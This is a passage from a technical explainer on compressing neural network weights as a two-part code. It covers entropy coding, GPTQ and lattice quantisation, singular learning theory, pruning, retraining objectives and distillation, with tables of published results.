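Some indices are much more common than others, so entropy coding shortens the message further. Huffman coding cut the weights in LeNet's first layer from 6 bits each to 4.4. For a fine grid, *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the average codelength as the differential entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, minus log₂ s. The differential entropy replaces log₂ R in the step calculation, so the best step doesn't change. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the differential entropy is log₂ σ + 2.05. A plain grid that reaches four standard deviations to either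 side has log₂ σ + 3 in its place, so entropy coding saves about one bit per weight.

The fine-grid formula is less accurate at low precision. It predicts that making the step 1.25 times as wide saves 0.32 bits per weight, but *LazyWeights* measured a saving of about 0.2 bits on a 4-bit version of the language model Phi-3.

Vector quantisation rounds several weights together. A grid divides the space of possible weights into cubes, whose corners are far from their centres, so rounder cells of the same volume have a lower average squared error. The possible gain is small because, with a fine step and entropy coding, a plain grid takes only 0.255 bits per weight more than the best possible code for independent Gaussian weights.

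Groups of eight weights can use the E8 lattice, which recovers about 0.11 of the 0.255 bits. Its points are the lists of eight whole numbers with an even sum, together with the same lists shifted by ½ in every position. Bob can compute the points from this rule, whereas a learned codebook of 65,536 eight-number entries would take 8.4 Mbits at 16 bits per number.

*EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) combined this lattice with entropy coding. At 4 bits per weight, the error in the weights of an image generator was about 24% lower than with NF4, a common 4-bit format, and the file was smaller. Each extra bit per weight halves the error, so a 24% reduction is equivalent to adding about 0.4 bits per weight. The lattice can account for only about a quarter of that gain, and most of the rest presumably comes from entropy coding.

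### Choosing the roundings together

Rounding every weight to its nearest grid point is often not the best choice, because errors in different weights can cancel. Suppose two inputs to a neuron are nearly always equal, both weights are 0.4, and only whole numbers are allowed. Nearest rounding turns both weights into 0, so the combined weight falls from 0.8 to 0. If we instead round the first weight to 0 and add the lost 0.4 to the second, the second becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1, so the combined weight is off by only 0.2.

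*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to large language models, one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weight matrix and the columns of X be the layer's inputs for some sample text. GPTQ chooses grid values Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, so that the layer's outputs change as little as possible. The second derivatives of this error form the matrix 𝐇 = 2XXᵀ.

The algorithm rounds one column of W to the grid, adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet, and moves on to the next column. After rounding weight q in a row, it changes the unrounded weights in that row by

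−(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [𝐇⁻¹]_qq × (𝐇⁻¹)_{:,q},

where quant(w_q) is the rounded value and the last factor is column q of the inverse matrix. This is Hassibi and Stork's correction for deleting a weight, except that the weight moves to the nearest grid point instead of zero.

GPTQ avoids the huge matrix of their method because its 𝐇 depends only on the layer's inputs. This 𝐇 has one entry for each pair of inputs, and all rows of W share it. An earlier version chose a separate rounding order for each row, always rounding the weight with the smallest error next. GPTQ uses the same fixed order for every row, which works nearly as well and needs far less computation. It could round a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on one GPU, with little loss of quality.

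GPTQ doesn't use the labels. It preserves each layer's outputs, which is only a proxy for Alice's goal of encoding the labels in few bits. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) points out that GPTQ also assumes that training has converged and therefore ignores the slope of the loss, which newer methods take into account. According to *REAL-Q* (2026), other extensions recompute each layer's inputs after rounding the earlier layers, so that later layers can correct for earlier errors.

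Two papers from 2025, *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* and *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, prove that GPTQ is equivalent to an algorithm that László Babai published in 1986 for finding a lattice point close to a given target. Finding the closest point is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The equivalence gives GPTQ a bound on its worst-case error if the grid is wide enough to include every weight.

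*WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) showed that GPTQ can still waste arbitrarily many bits because it uses the same step for every column. The best step for a column is inversely proportional to the square root of its input's unpredictable variance, the part that cannot be predicted from the inputs whose weights are still to be rounded. This is the one-weight rule with unpredictable variance in place of curvature. If this variance is 1 for half of the columns and 0.01 for the other half, using one step for all of them takes 1.17 more bits per weight than using the best steps, for the same output error. The WaterSIC method uses the best steps and comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the theoretical limit for Gaussian weights on a fine grid.

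Sending one step per column takes few bits. For image labels, Bob could even calculate the steps himself, since he has the images and can run them through the layers he has already decoded.

The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with roughly a billion weights, on a standard text. The last column converts the rise in perplexity into bits per token.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity | Extra bits per token |
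|---|---|---|
| Original (16) | 9.76 | – |
| 4 | 9.92 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 10.57 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 16.19 | 0.730 |
| 1 | 82.44 | 3.08 |

The one-weight formula predicts that removing a bit doubles the step and quadruples the extra length of the encoded data. Here the extra length grew by a factor of between four and six. Going from 2 bits to 3 shortens the message once Alice has more than about 1.6 billion tokens of such text to send for every billion weights. Going from 3 to 4 shortens it once she has more than about 11 billion.

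### When the curvature is zero

The step formula fails when the curvature is zero, because log₂ h is then minus infinity. Networks have many directions with zero curvature. For example, a tiny network with output w₁w₂x makes the same predictions when (w₁, w₂) is (2, 3), (1, 6) or (4, 1.5), so the loss is constant along the curve w₁w₂ = 6. Neural networks violate two assumptions of the classical theory: that different parameters always give different distributions, and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution changes in each direction, has no flat directions.

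Urdshals and colleagues replace curvature by volume, using Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If the loss for a single weight w is w², it is below ε when |w| is below √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, |w| must be below ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼, even though the curvature at the minimum is zero. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In a classical model λ is always d/2, but in a network it can be much smaller.

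They use these volumes to build a two-part code. Alice and Bob first agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution the network can produce has a KL divergence of at most ε from one on the list. Each listed distribution gets a codeword of length log(total volume / volume of the weight settings close to it). Alice sends the codeword for the distribution closest to her best fit and then encodes the data with that distribution.

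If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the message is longer than one encoded with the true distribution by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. A coarser list would add more to the encoded data than it saves, and a finer list would distinguish between distributions that n examples can't tell apart. With λ = d/2 and m = 1, we get the classical (d/2) log n back.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. It shows that such a code exists, but Alice and Bob could not use it for a large network, because they cannot compute all the volumes.

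Urdshals and colleagues then give a less formal argument for ordinary grids. A grid cell with step s has a volume of about s^d. If this equals V(ε), each weight needs about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits

to keep the rise in loss below ε. However, a cell can have the right volume and still stick out of the low-loss region. Suppose that one weight has the loss w² and another has no effect at all. A cubic cell must have sides of about √ε, so the grid uses ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for each of the two weights. The rule gives half as many, and Alice can only get there by using a much larger step for the weight with no effect.

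### Testing the rule on Pythia

To test the rule, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between 2,000 and 90,000 steps into training. For each saved model, they limited the weights to a range from −m to m, rounded them to an evenly spaced grid and chose the m that gave the lowest loss. They then looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per token, a tolerance they chose because the loss curves bend sharply there.

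The critical number of intervals rose with the estimated λ, and the relation was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 or more. Other tolerances gave similar curves. Setting m to the largest weight instead of optimising it gave worse fits.

These fits support the rule less than the R² suggests. The rule predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, grows linearly with λ, but the straight lines were fitted to the number of intervals itself. λ and the number of intervals also both rise during training, and the plots against the training step look much like the plots against λ. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same checkpoints would correlate well.

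The estimates of λ have problems of their own. The method makes small random changes to the trained weights, with a pull towards low loss and another pull back to the starting point. It then calculates

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the changed networks − loss of the trained network),

where nβ is the strength of the pull towards low loss. The estimates came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Taken literally, λ = 500 and a tolerance of 0.5 would mean that 500 bits are enough for a whole language model.

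The settings probably explain part of this. In a classical model, a direction with curvature h should contribute ½ to λ. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the pull back to the start to 300, so the contribution is ½ × 30h/(30h + 300), which is only about 0.05 when h = 1. They acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistic for large networks and depend on the settings, so they compare them only between checkpoints of the same model. They also call the assumption of independent examples a severe weakness for text, although treating each full-length chunk as one example makes it more reasonable.

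### Are models trained on more text harder to round?

In the one-weight formula, more data justifies more bits because the same loss per label adds up over more labels. Experiments on language models suggest that the loss per token from a given rounding also grows with the amount of training text.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small language models on up to 26 billion tokens and then rounded them with GPTQ. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and P bits per weight, the rise in loss was close to

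C · D^(γ_D) / N^(γ_N) · e^(−P/γ_post),

with constants fitted to the results. Models with more training tokens per parameter lost more. At low precision, further training could even make the rounded model worse. Their explanation is that a model trained on more text has packed more information into its weights, so errors in the weights do more damage.

In the one-weight formula, the rise in loss, hs²/24, also depends exponentially on P, since each extra bit divides it by four. The formula doesn't contain n, so the dependence on D must come from growing curvature or a growing range of weights. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that the rise in loss grew as D^0.53 in Pythia models. If curvature alone caused this, nh would grow as D^1.53 when Alice sends the training text itself. Four times as much text would then justify 1.5 more bits per weight instead of one.

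Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of text is the main cause. They point to the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps and is usually lowered towards the end. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model for different durations, from 10 to 100 billion tokens, and found about the same damage for each after the learning rate had come down. They argue that longer training in the earlier studies went together with different learning-rate schedules.

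Their explanation fits the one-weight formula well. If all weights have the same step s, the expected rise in loss is s²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated this sum during training and found that, like the damage from rounding, it was stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly as the rate fell. Training on more text can still increase the damage, since in a 70-million-parameter model it grew slowly with the number of tokens even under their preferred schedule. Pythia's learning rate also fell during training, so the same objection applies to comparisons between its checkpoints, including those of Urdshals and colleagues.

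Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the weights from several recent points in a training run with a constant learning rate. The averaged model was worse at full precision than a model trained with a lowered learning rate, but better at 3 bits per weight.

### How many bits weights take in 2026

Most large language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight bits for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the fraction (the digits after the binary point). Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* that each exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information, because a few values are very common and most never occur. Huffman coding the exponents reduces the total to about 11 bits per weight without changing any weight. This shrinks Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, and its outputs stay exactly the same.

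Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) losslessly compressed LLM weights in a range of formats to within 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight of the entropy (*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*). This entropy is a limit only for codes that treat each weight as an independent draw from its layer's distribution, so a code that used patterns across weights could in principle go lower. They also report that plain 4-bit formats take 6 to 10 times their entropy, which means that the weights contain only 0.4 to 0.7 bits each. Nearly all the weights must then have rounded to the same few values, which makes the possible saving less of an opportunity than it sounds. In formats that rescale small groups of weights to preserve accuracy, the stored size was only 1.1 to 1.3 times the entropy.

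Lossless coding can't remove the sign and the seven digits after the exponent, which look almost random. Alice doesn't need most of those digits, so rounding saves her far more bits than lossless coding does. A popular 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores 16 weights in 4 bits each with a shared 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. Newer methods drop the fixed width and rely on entropy coding. *Float8@2bits* (2026), for example, keeps the weights in an 8-bit format but adjusts them, without needing sample text, so that a few values become very common. An entropy coder then shrinks the file.

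In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, much of the damage at low precision comes from the code used for the weights. At 2.125 bits per weight, GPTQ with fixed-width codewords adds 2.56 bits per token to the encoded text. With Huffman coding, which allows a finer grid in the same space, it adds 0.52. Lifar and colleagues reduced this to 0.22 by using a different step for each column, and to 0.07 by also retraining the scales that multiply the rows and columns of the rounded weights.

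## Retraining: choosing weights that are cheaper to send

Many settings of the weights predict the labels about equally well, so Alice should look for one with a short description. She can keep training until she finds one, because the search doesn't lengthen the message. Even after a thousand training runs, she sends only the network that gives the shortest message.

Engineers mostly retrain to repair the damage from pruning and rounding, and this shortens the encoded labels. Some methods also add the parameters' code length to the training loss, so that training shortens both parts of the message.

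### Deep Compression step by step

Han and colleagues combined pruning, rounding and Huffman coding in a pipeline they called Deep Compression:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Remove every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold.
3. Retrain the remaining weights, with the removed ones held at zero.
4. Cluster each layer's weights with k-means and replace each weight by the shared value of its cluster.
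5. Fine-tune the shared values on the training labels.
6. Huffman-code the cluster indices and the gaps between positions.

K-means ignores the labels, but the fine-tuning in step 5 uses the loss. Raising a shared value C_k raises every weight in its cluster by the same amount, so the effects on the loss 𝓛 add up:

∂𝓛/∂C_k = Σ ∂𝓛/∂W_ij, summed over all weights W_ij in cluster k.

In the first layer of LeNet-300-100, this step adjusts only 64 numbers, which stand for about 18,800 weights. The encoded labels get shorter, while the description of the network stays the same length because each weight remains in its cluster.

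| Network | Original | Compressed | Factor before Huffman coding | Final factor | Test error before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 1,070 KB | 27 KB | 32 | 40 | 1.64% / 1.58% |
| LeNet-5 | 1,720 KB | 44 KB | 33 | 39 | 0.80% / 0.74% |
| AlexNet | 240 MB | 6.9 MB | 27 | 35 | 42.78% / 42.78% |
| VGG-16 | 552 MB | 11.3 MB | 31 | 49 | 31.50% / 31.17% |

LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. LeNet-5 classifies MNIST digits, and VGG-16 ImageNet photographs.

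Han and colleagues report that AlexNet takes up 27 MB after pruning, 8.9 MB after rounding and 6.9 MB after Huffman coding. The 27 MB leaves out the positions of the remaining weights, which add about 3 MB. With these included, pruning shrinks the file by a factor of 8, rounding by another 3.4 and Huffman coding by another 1.3. Pruning accounts for 90% of the megabytes saved, partly because it comes first, when each weight still takes 32 bits.

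Pruning and rounding also work better together than alone. Each method alone began to lose a lot of accuracy once it shrank the network below 8% of its original size. Together they shrank it to 3%, just under one bit per original weight, with no loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues explain that pruning leaves AlexNet with 6.7 million weights to round instead of 60 million, so the same number of shared values fits them more closely.

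If the two savings multiplied, two methods that each reach 8% of the original size would reach 0.6% together. The pipeline compresses much less than that, partly because it also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. In AlexNet, 11% of the weights remain and each position takes 4 bits, so the positions alone take up 1.4% of the original size. Rounding the weights' values does not shorten the positions.

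### Soft weight-sharing

Retraining in Deep Compression can't change which weights are zero or which cluster a weight belongs to. Ullrich, Meeds and Welling (2017), in *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression*, let training decide both. They revived a method that Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in 1992 to reduce overfitting, and minimised

− log p(labels | images, w) − τ Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ N(wᵢ | μⱼ, σⱼ²).

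The second term is a code for the weights based on a mixture of bell curves. Curve j has centre μⱼ, width σⱼ and share πⱼ, and training adjusts these numbers along with the weights. A weight takes few bits to send if it lies close to the centre of a narrow curve with a large share, so this term pulls each weight towards a nearby centre. Fitting the labels moves the centres towards values that predict well.

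One curve stays centred on zero with a share of 0.999, and the weights assigned to it are pruned. Naming this curve takes 0.0014 bits, while naming one of the 16 others takes about 14 bits if they split the remaining share evenly. After training, each weight is set to the mean of the curve that best accounts for it, and Alice sends the means and the index of each weight's curve.

Curves also merge when the network can fit the labels without keeping the curves separate. According to *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020), the original 17 curves were reduced to 6 in the experiments on LeNet. In an early run on LeNet-300-100, Ullrich and colleagues reached a compression factor of 64, with accuracy falling from 98.11% to 98.06%. The parameters then take about 133 kbits to send, somewhat fewer than the uniform code uses.

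The penalty isn't quite a codelength, because a bell curve gives a density, not a probability. To get a number of bits, we have to multiply the density by the width of a rounding cell. Once a curve becomes narrower than the cell, the penalty includes reductions in length that no code could achieve, and it can fall without limit as σⱼ shrinks. Ullrich and colleagues saw the widths collapse to zero, after which weights could no longer move between curves, and suggested an extra penalty on very narrow curves.

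### Counting the non-zero weights

A simpler objective adds a fixed amount for each non-zero weight. For n labels, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, minimise

average loss + λ ‖w‖₀,

where ‖w‖₀, the L0 norm, is the number of non-zero weights. Over all n labels, the penalty comes to nλ nats for each non-zero weight.

This corresponds to an exact code if Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a fraction p of weights to keep and on b bits for each value. With d weights, of which k are non-zero, the network takes

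d log₂(1/(1 − p)) + k [b + log₂((1 − p)/p)] bits.

The first term is constant, and the bracket is the code length Alice saves by removing a weight. In the earlier pruning example, the saving was 9.5 bits, or 6.6 nats, so λ should be 6.6/n. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between statistical models, is another case of this penalty. It adds ½ ln n nats per parameter, the classical code length from the step calculation, so λ = 5.5/n for MNIST.

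Louizos and colleagues used λ = 0.1/n for one of their MNIST networks, which is equivalent to 0.14 bits per weight. They removed whole neurons, so the mask took almost no bits, but storing a 6-bit value for each remaining weight would alone justify λ = 4.2/n. Their network kept about 69,000 of the 266,000 weights in LeNet-300-100, with a test error of 1.4%. Setting λ separately for each layer reduced the number of weights to about 27,000 but raised the error to 1.8%.

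Gradient descent can't minimise the number of nonzero weights directly, because each weight's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the weight leaves zero. Louizos and colleagues multiply each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 and train the gate's distribution. To sample a gate, they draw a random number between 0 and 1, with a trained parameter that pushes it towards one end. They then stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Gates can therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1, while the values in between let gradients through. The penalty uses the probability that the gate is open, which changes smoothly. Neurons that share a gate are removed or kept together.

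### Entropy in the loss

The L0 penalty is the same for a rare value as for a common one. Wiedemann, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, count the bits an entropy coder would need. They give each layer a short list of permitted values and minimise

− log₂ p(labels | images, w) + α d H(μ),

where μ lists how often each value occurs among the d weights and H(μ) is the entropy of that list in bits. Alice also has to send the values and their frequencies. For a layer like LeNet's first, with 21 values, these take only about 1 kbit.

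Zero is just one of the values, so the objective covers pruning too. If a fraction p of the weights is non-zero, then

H(μ) = H(p) + p · H(non-zero values).

The first term is the ideal mask code and the second is the entropy-coded values, so training can trade one against the other and doesn't have to produce many zeros. In the last layer of LeNet-5, direct training produced weights with low entropy even though they were neither sparse nor limited to a few values.

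The frequencies jump whenever a weight changes value, so Wiedemann and colleagues also had to smooth their objective. They give each weight a probability for each permitted value, and the entropy term uses these probabilities averaged across the weights. During training, random noise added to the neurons' sums simulates the uncertainty about the weights. After training, each weight takes its most probable value.

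This worked on the small LeNets. On a 15-layer network for CIFAR-10, the noise stayed too large, and the smoothed loss was no longer a good estimate of the final rounded network's loss. The test error was 14.3%. Pruning the network before minimising the entropy reduced it to 10.9%.

| Method on LeNet-300-100 | Test error | Parameter cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Compression | 1.58% | 216 kbits |
| Soft weight-sharing | 1.94% | 133 kbits |
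| Pruning, then entropy training | 1.80% | 93 kbits |
| Entropy training alone | 2.24% | 84 kbits |

### Training with rounded weights

Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights during training but leaves the parameter cost out of the loss. Its objective is

− Σ log₂ p_Q(w)(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where Q(w) is the network with every weight rounded to the grid. If each of the d weights takes b bits, the parameter cost is always d·b. As Wiedemann and colleagues point out, a code that treats all permitted values as equally likely adds only a constant, so minimising the total is the same as ordinary training. Quantisation-aware training therefore looks for the shortest encoding of the labels at a fixed parameter cost. To find the best b, Alice has to repeat it for several grids and compare the totals.

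Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the weight's gradient would be zero too. The usual remedy is the straight-through gradient. Training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight, computes the loss with the rounded copy, and updates the full-precision copy as if rounding had a slope of 1. Suppose the grid consists of whole numbers and a weight is at 0.4, so the network uses 0. If a larger value would lower the loss, the full-precision copy gradually increases, and once it passes 0.5 the network switches to 1.

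Louizos and colleagues note that straight-through gradients are biased when the rounded quantity is a gate. They are also biased when it is a weight. If a weight's best value is 0.4 but it must be rounded to 0 or 1, the gradient pushes the hidden copy up while the network uses 0 and down while it uses 1. The copy then hovers around 0.5, and the network may end up with 1, although 0 is the better choice.

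### Training for accuracy instead of total length

Several of these objectives multiply the parameters' codelength by a factor, and training minimises the total codelength only if that factor is 1. In practice researchers set it by looking at accuracy. Ullrich and colleagues used τ = 0.005, and in later runs they tuned 13 settings, including τ, with a search program that balanced accuracy against file size. Wiedemann and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 to some value below 1. Deep Compression has no such factor, but Han and colleagues chose its settings to keep the accuracy unchanged.

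If the length of the encoded weights is multiplied by a factor α in the loss, then at the optimum the last bit added to the weights shortens the encoded labels by only α bits. With α = 0.005, Alice would send a whole extra bit to save a two-hundredth of a bit. That makes sense if the network will see more data, because minimising label length + α × weight length is the same as minimising weight length + label length/α, which is the total for 1/α times as many labels with the same average loss. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training labels, α = 0.005 suits a list of 12 million labels. It is a reasonable choice for a network on a phone but a poor one for sending only the 60,000 labels.

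Han and colleagues compressed AlexNet using 8 bits per weight in the convolutional layers and 5 in the others. They also tried 4 and 2 bits respectively, which raised the test error by 2 percentage points. That version would have saved at least 12 Mbits even after Huffman coding, or more than 9 bits per training label. Each extra mistake would have to add more than 450 bits to the encoded labels to cancel this saving, so Alice should almost certainly send the less accurate network.

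The objection is correct about what these methods minimise. Their messages are still valid, but we can't tell from the published sizes how short the total could have been. Alice can find out by trying several factors and adding the lengths of the two parts each time.

### Which pruning method gives the shortest total

Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, did add up both parts. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on English Wikipedia text. It had 308 million weights, and they compared three ways of penalising the non-zero ones:

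- The minimax method trains a probability for each weight to be present, and avoids random sampling by turning the problem into a contest between minimising and maximising steps.
- The smooth count replaces the number of non-zero weights by Σ(1 − e^(−β|wᵢ|)), which adds almost nothing for a tiny weight and almost 1 for a large one.
- Relaxed L1 adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. This shrinks useful weights as well as useless ones, so after pruning they drop the penalty and retrain the weights that remain.

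After training, a binary search finds the highest pruning threshold that keeps the loss within a set tolerance. The table gives total lengths in megabytes, including the model. Zstandard is a compression program that doesn't use a neural network.

| Text | Zstandard | 308M weights, unpruned | Best smaller unpruned model | Minimax | Smooth count | Relaxed L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MB | 195 | 1,270 | 70 | 94 | 61 | 61 |
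| 1.2 GB | 802 | 1,410 | 254 | 299 | 239 | 214 |
| 6.2 GB | 4,010 | 2,060 | 1,080 | 1,220 | 973 | 971 |

Relaxed L1 and the smooth count were the best methods, and the smooth count removed somewhat more weights from image classifiers. The minimax method did worse throughout, which Barth and von Petersenn attribute to the difficulty of minimax optimisation.

Pruning gains less over the smaller unpruned models, which had 4 or 25 million weights. Relaxed L1 shortened the total by 10% to 16% compared with the best of these. Most of the gain over the large unpruned model therefore comes from having fewer weights, which Alice can also get by training a small network from the start. The remaining gain still supports training a large network and then shrinking it.

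These totals also leave out rounding. The unpruned model takes about 1.2 GB because each weight is stored in 32 bits. At 4 bits per weight it would take 154 MB, and its total on the largest text would be about 980 MB if its predictions hardly changed. That is about the same as the best pruned model's total, although Alice could round the pruned model too.

The models with the lowest test loss were slightly larger than those with the shortest total code length. Barth and von Petersenn say that theory doesn't yet fully explain this. The 32-bit values may be part of the reason, since they use more bits than necessary for every extra weight.

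### Repeated patterns in the weights

A count of non-zero weights misses patterns among them, as Barth and von Petersenn acknowledge. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, use a code for one such pattern, repeated blocks. They cut the d weights into blocks of s weights and allow only k different blocks, called motifs. If each value takes q bits, the description takes at most

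k s q + (d/s) ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits,

plus a constant for the decoding program. The first term lists the motifs and the second says which motif goes where. A million weights in blocks of 8, with 256 motifs and 32-bit values, take 1.07 Mbits, or about one bit per weight. With blocks of a single weight, this is the codebook from Deep Compression.

Networks trained under this constraint reportedly lost little or no performance. One motif always consisted entirely of zeros, yet fewer than 1% of the weights ended up at zero, so pruning can't explain the shorter descriptions.

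Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also argue that ordinary training already makes weights simpler. They estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights of 200 trained networks and found it was lower than for random initial weights. Their method cuts the weights' bits into small blocks and looks up how often short programs produce each one. Blocks that these programs produce often count as simple, and repeated blocks add little to the estimate.

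The lower estimates suggest that trained weights have more repetition in small blocks, which practical codes can use, but they don't show that the weights have a lower Kolmogorov complexity. The initial weights come from a pseudorandom generator, so a short program and a seed reproduce them exactly, and the block method can't detect that. A program can also reproduce the trained weights by running the training again. For an MNIST network, Bob would need the training program, the seed and the labels. The labels take 199 kbits however many weights the network has. This description doesn't help Alice, because it contains the labels she wants to send.

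### Codes for any pattern

Zeros, shared values and repeated blocks are only some of the patterns weights can have. Shaw and colleagues ask for a code that can use any pattern a computer program can express. They call a two-part code universal if, for any dataset, its shortest message is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest message under any other two-part code. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data.

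They prove that transformers can approach this ideal. In their construction, most of the weights form an interpreter that imitates a general-purpose computer, and extra vectors placed in front of the network's input hold the program. The interpreter is the same for every program, so it adds only a constant to the message length, while a program of m bits adds m bits. More layers allow longer computations, and more input vectors allow more memory. As both grow, the length of the shortest message comes within a constant of the universal code's.

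A code tied to one imitated computer would be awkward to train with, so Shaw and colleagues prove a similar result for a mixture of bell curves, much like the one in soft weight-sharing. The result requires all the layers to use the same weights. Gradient descent can work on the resulting objective. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant in the guarantee can exceed the reduction in message length on a small dataset, and that the theorem concerns the shortest message, which training may not find.

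Parity was the task on which training failed to find their hand-built network. It involves deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. In the table, "Longer strings" means accuracy on strings longer than those in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Parameter cost | Data cost | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 bits | 56.4% |
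| Random | Total codelength | 2,800,000 bits | 240 bits | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Total codelength | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

All three networks got every training example right. The hand-built network's total code length was about 3,200 times shorter than the one training reached from random weights, so the objective itself favours the solution that works on longer strings.

To find the cause of the failure, Shaw and colleagues used a smaller network that only had to copy its input. When training started from random weights, the bell curves merged into one broad curve, while the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. Ullrich and colleagues had described how this can happen. The curves and the weights attract each other, which also draws the curves together unless the labels keep them apart. Random weights start without clusters, and one broad curve describes them well. Ullrich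 and colleagues started from a trained network and spread the curves over the range of its weights, which may be why several of their curves survived.

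## Distillation: a smaller student, or a record of its training

Pruning and rounding shorten the description of a network that Alice has already trained. In distillation, she trains a second network, the student, to imitate the first one, the teacher, and sends only the student. The teacher can be a huge network or the average of several without lengthening the message, because Alice uses it only to search for good student weights.

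The length of the parameter code is then the number of student weights times the bits per weight, as for any other network. In a method from 2026, Alice tells Bob which examples to train on and he repeats the student's training, so she sends no weights.

### What the student imitates

Alice can train a student to copy the teacher's hard labels, meaning the teacher's most probable class for each image, which lets her use images that nobody has labelled. She can also train it to copy soft outputs, the teacher's probabilities for all the classes. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes work from 2006 in which single networks were trained to mimic ensembles, groups of models that average their predictions. The single networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate.

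Soft outputs carry more information than hard labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. For another 2 it may be the other way round. The student could learn from these probabilities which 2s look like 3s, but they are so small that they hardly affect the cross-entropy loss.

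Ba and Caruana got around this by training on the logits, the numbers that a network's last step turns into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues instead divided the logits zᵢ by a temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

With logits of 10, 20 and 30, the third class gets a probability above 0.9999 at the usual temperature of 1. At a temperature of 20, the three probabilities are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, so all of them affect the loss. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses a temperature of 1 after training. At very high temperatures, the method is equivalent to matching the student's logits to the teacher's, provided the logits average zero for each image.

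On MNIST, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A student with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against that class, it correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

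Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, added hints from the teacher's middle layer. Their students had more layers than the teacher but far fewer units in each, which makes a network hard to train. They first trained the lower half of the student, with a small extra layer on top, to predict the output of the teacher's middle layer. Then they dropped the extra layer, so Alice doesn't have to send it, and trained the whole student on the labels and the teacher's soft outputs.

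Under a tight limit on computation per image, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 failed for networks with more than 5 layers. Training on soft outputs worked for up to 7 layers, and training with hints worked for 13.

### The bits in a student

The best FitNets were more accurate than their teacher, but all of them are large compared with the labels. The last two columns of the table assume that Alice can round the weights to 4 bits without changing the predictions, which Romero and colleagues did not test.

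| Network for CIFAR-10 | Weights | Test accuracy | Parameter cost at 4 bits | Multiple of the uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9 million | 90.18% | 36 Mbits | 217 |
| 19-layer student | 2.5 million | 91.61% | 10 Mbits | 60 |
| 13-layer student | 1.6 million | 91.10% | 6.4 Mbits | 39 |
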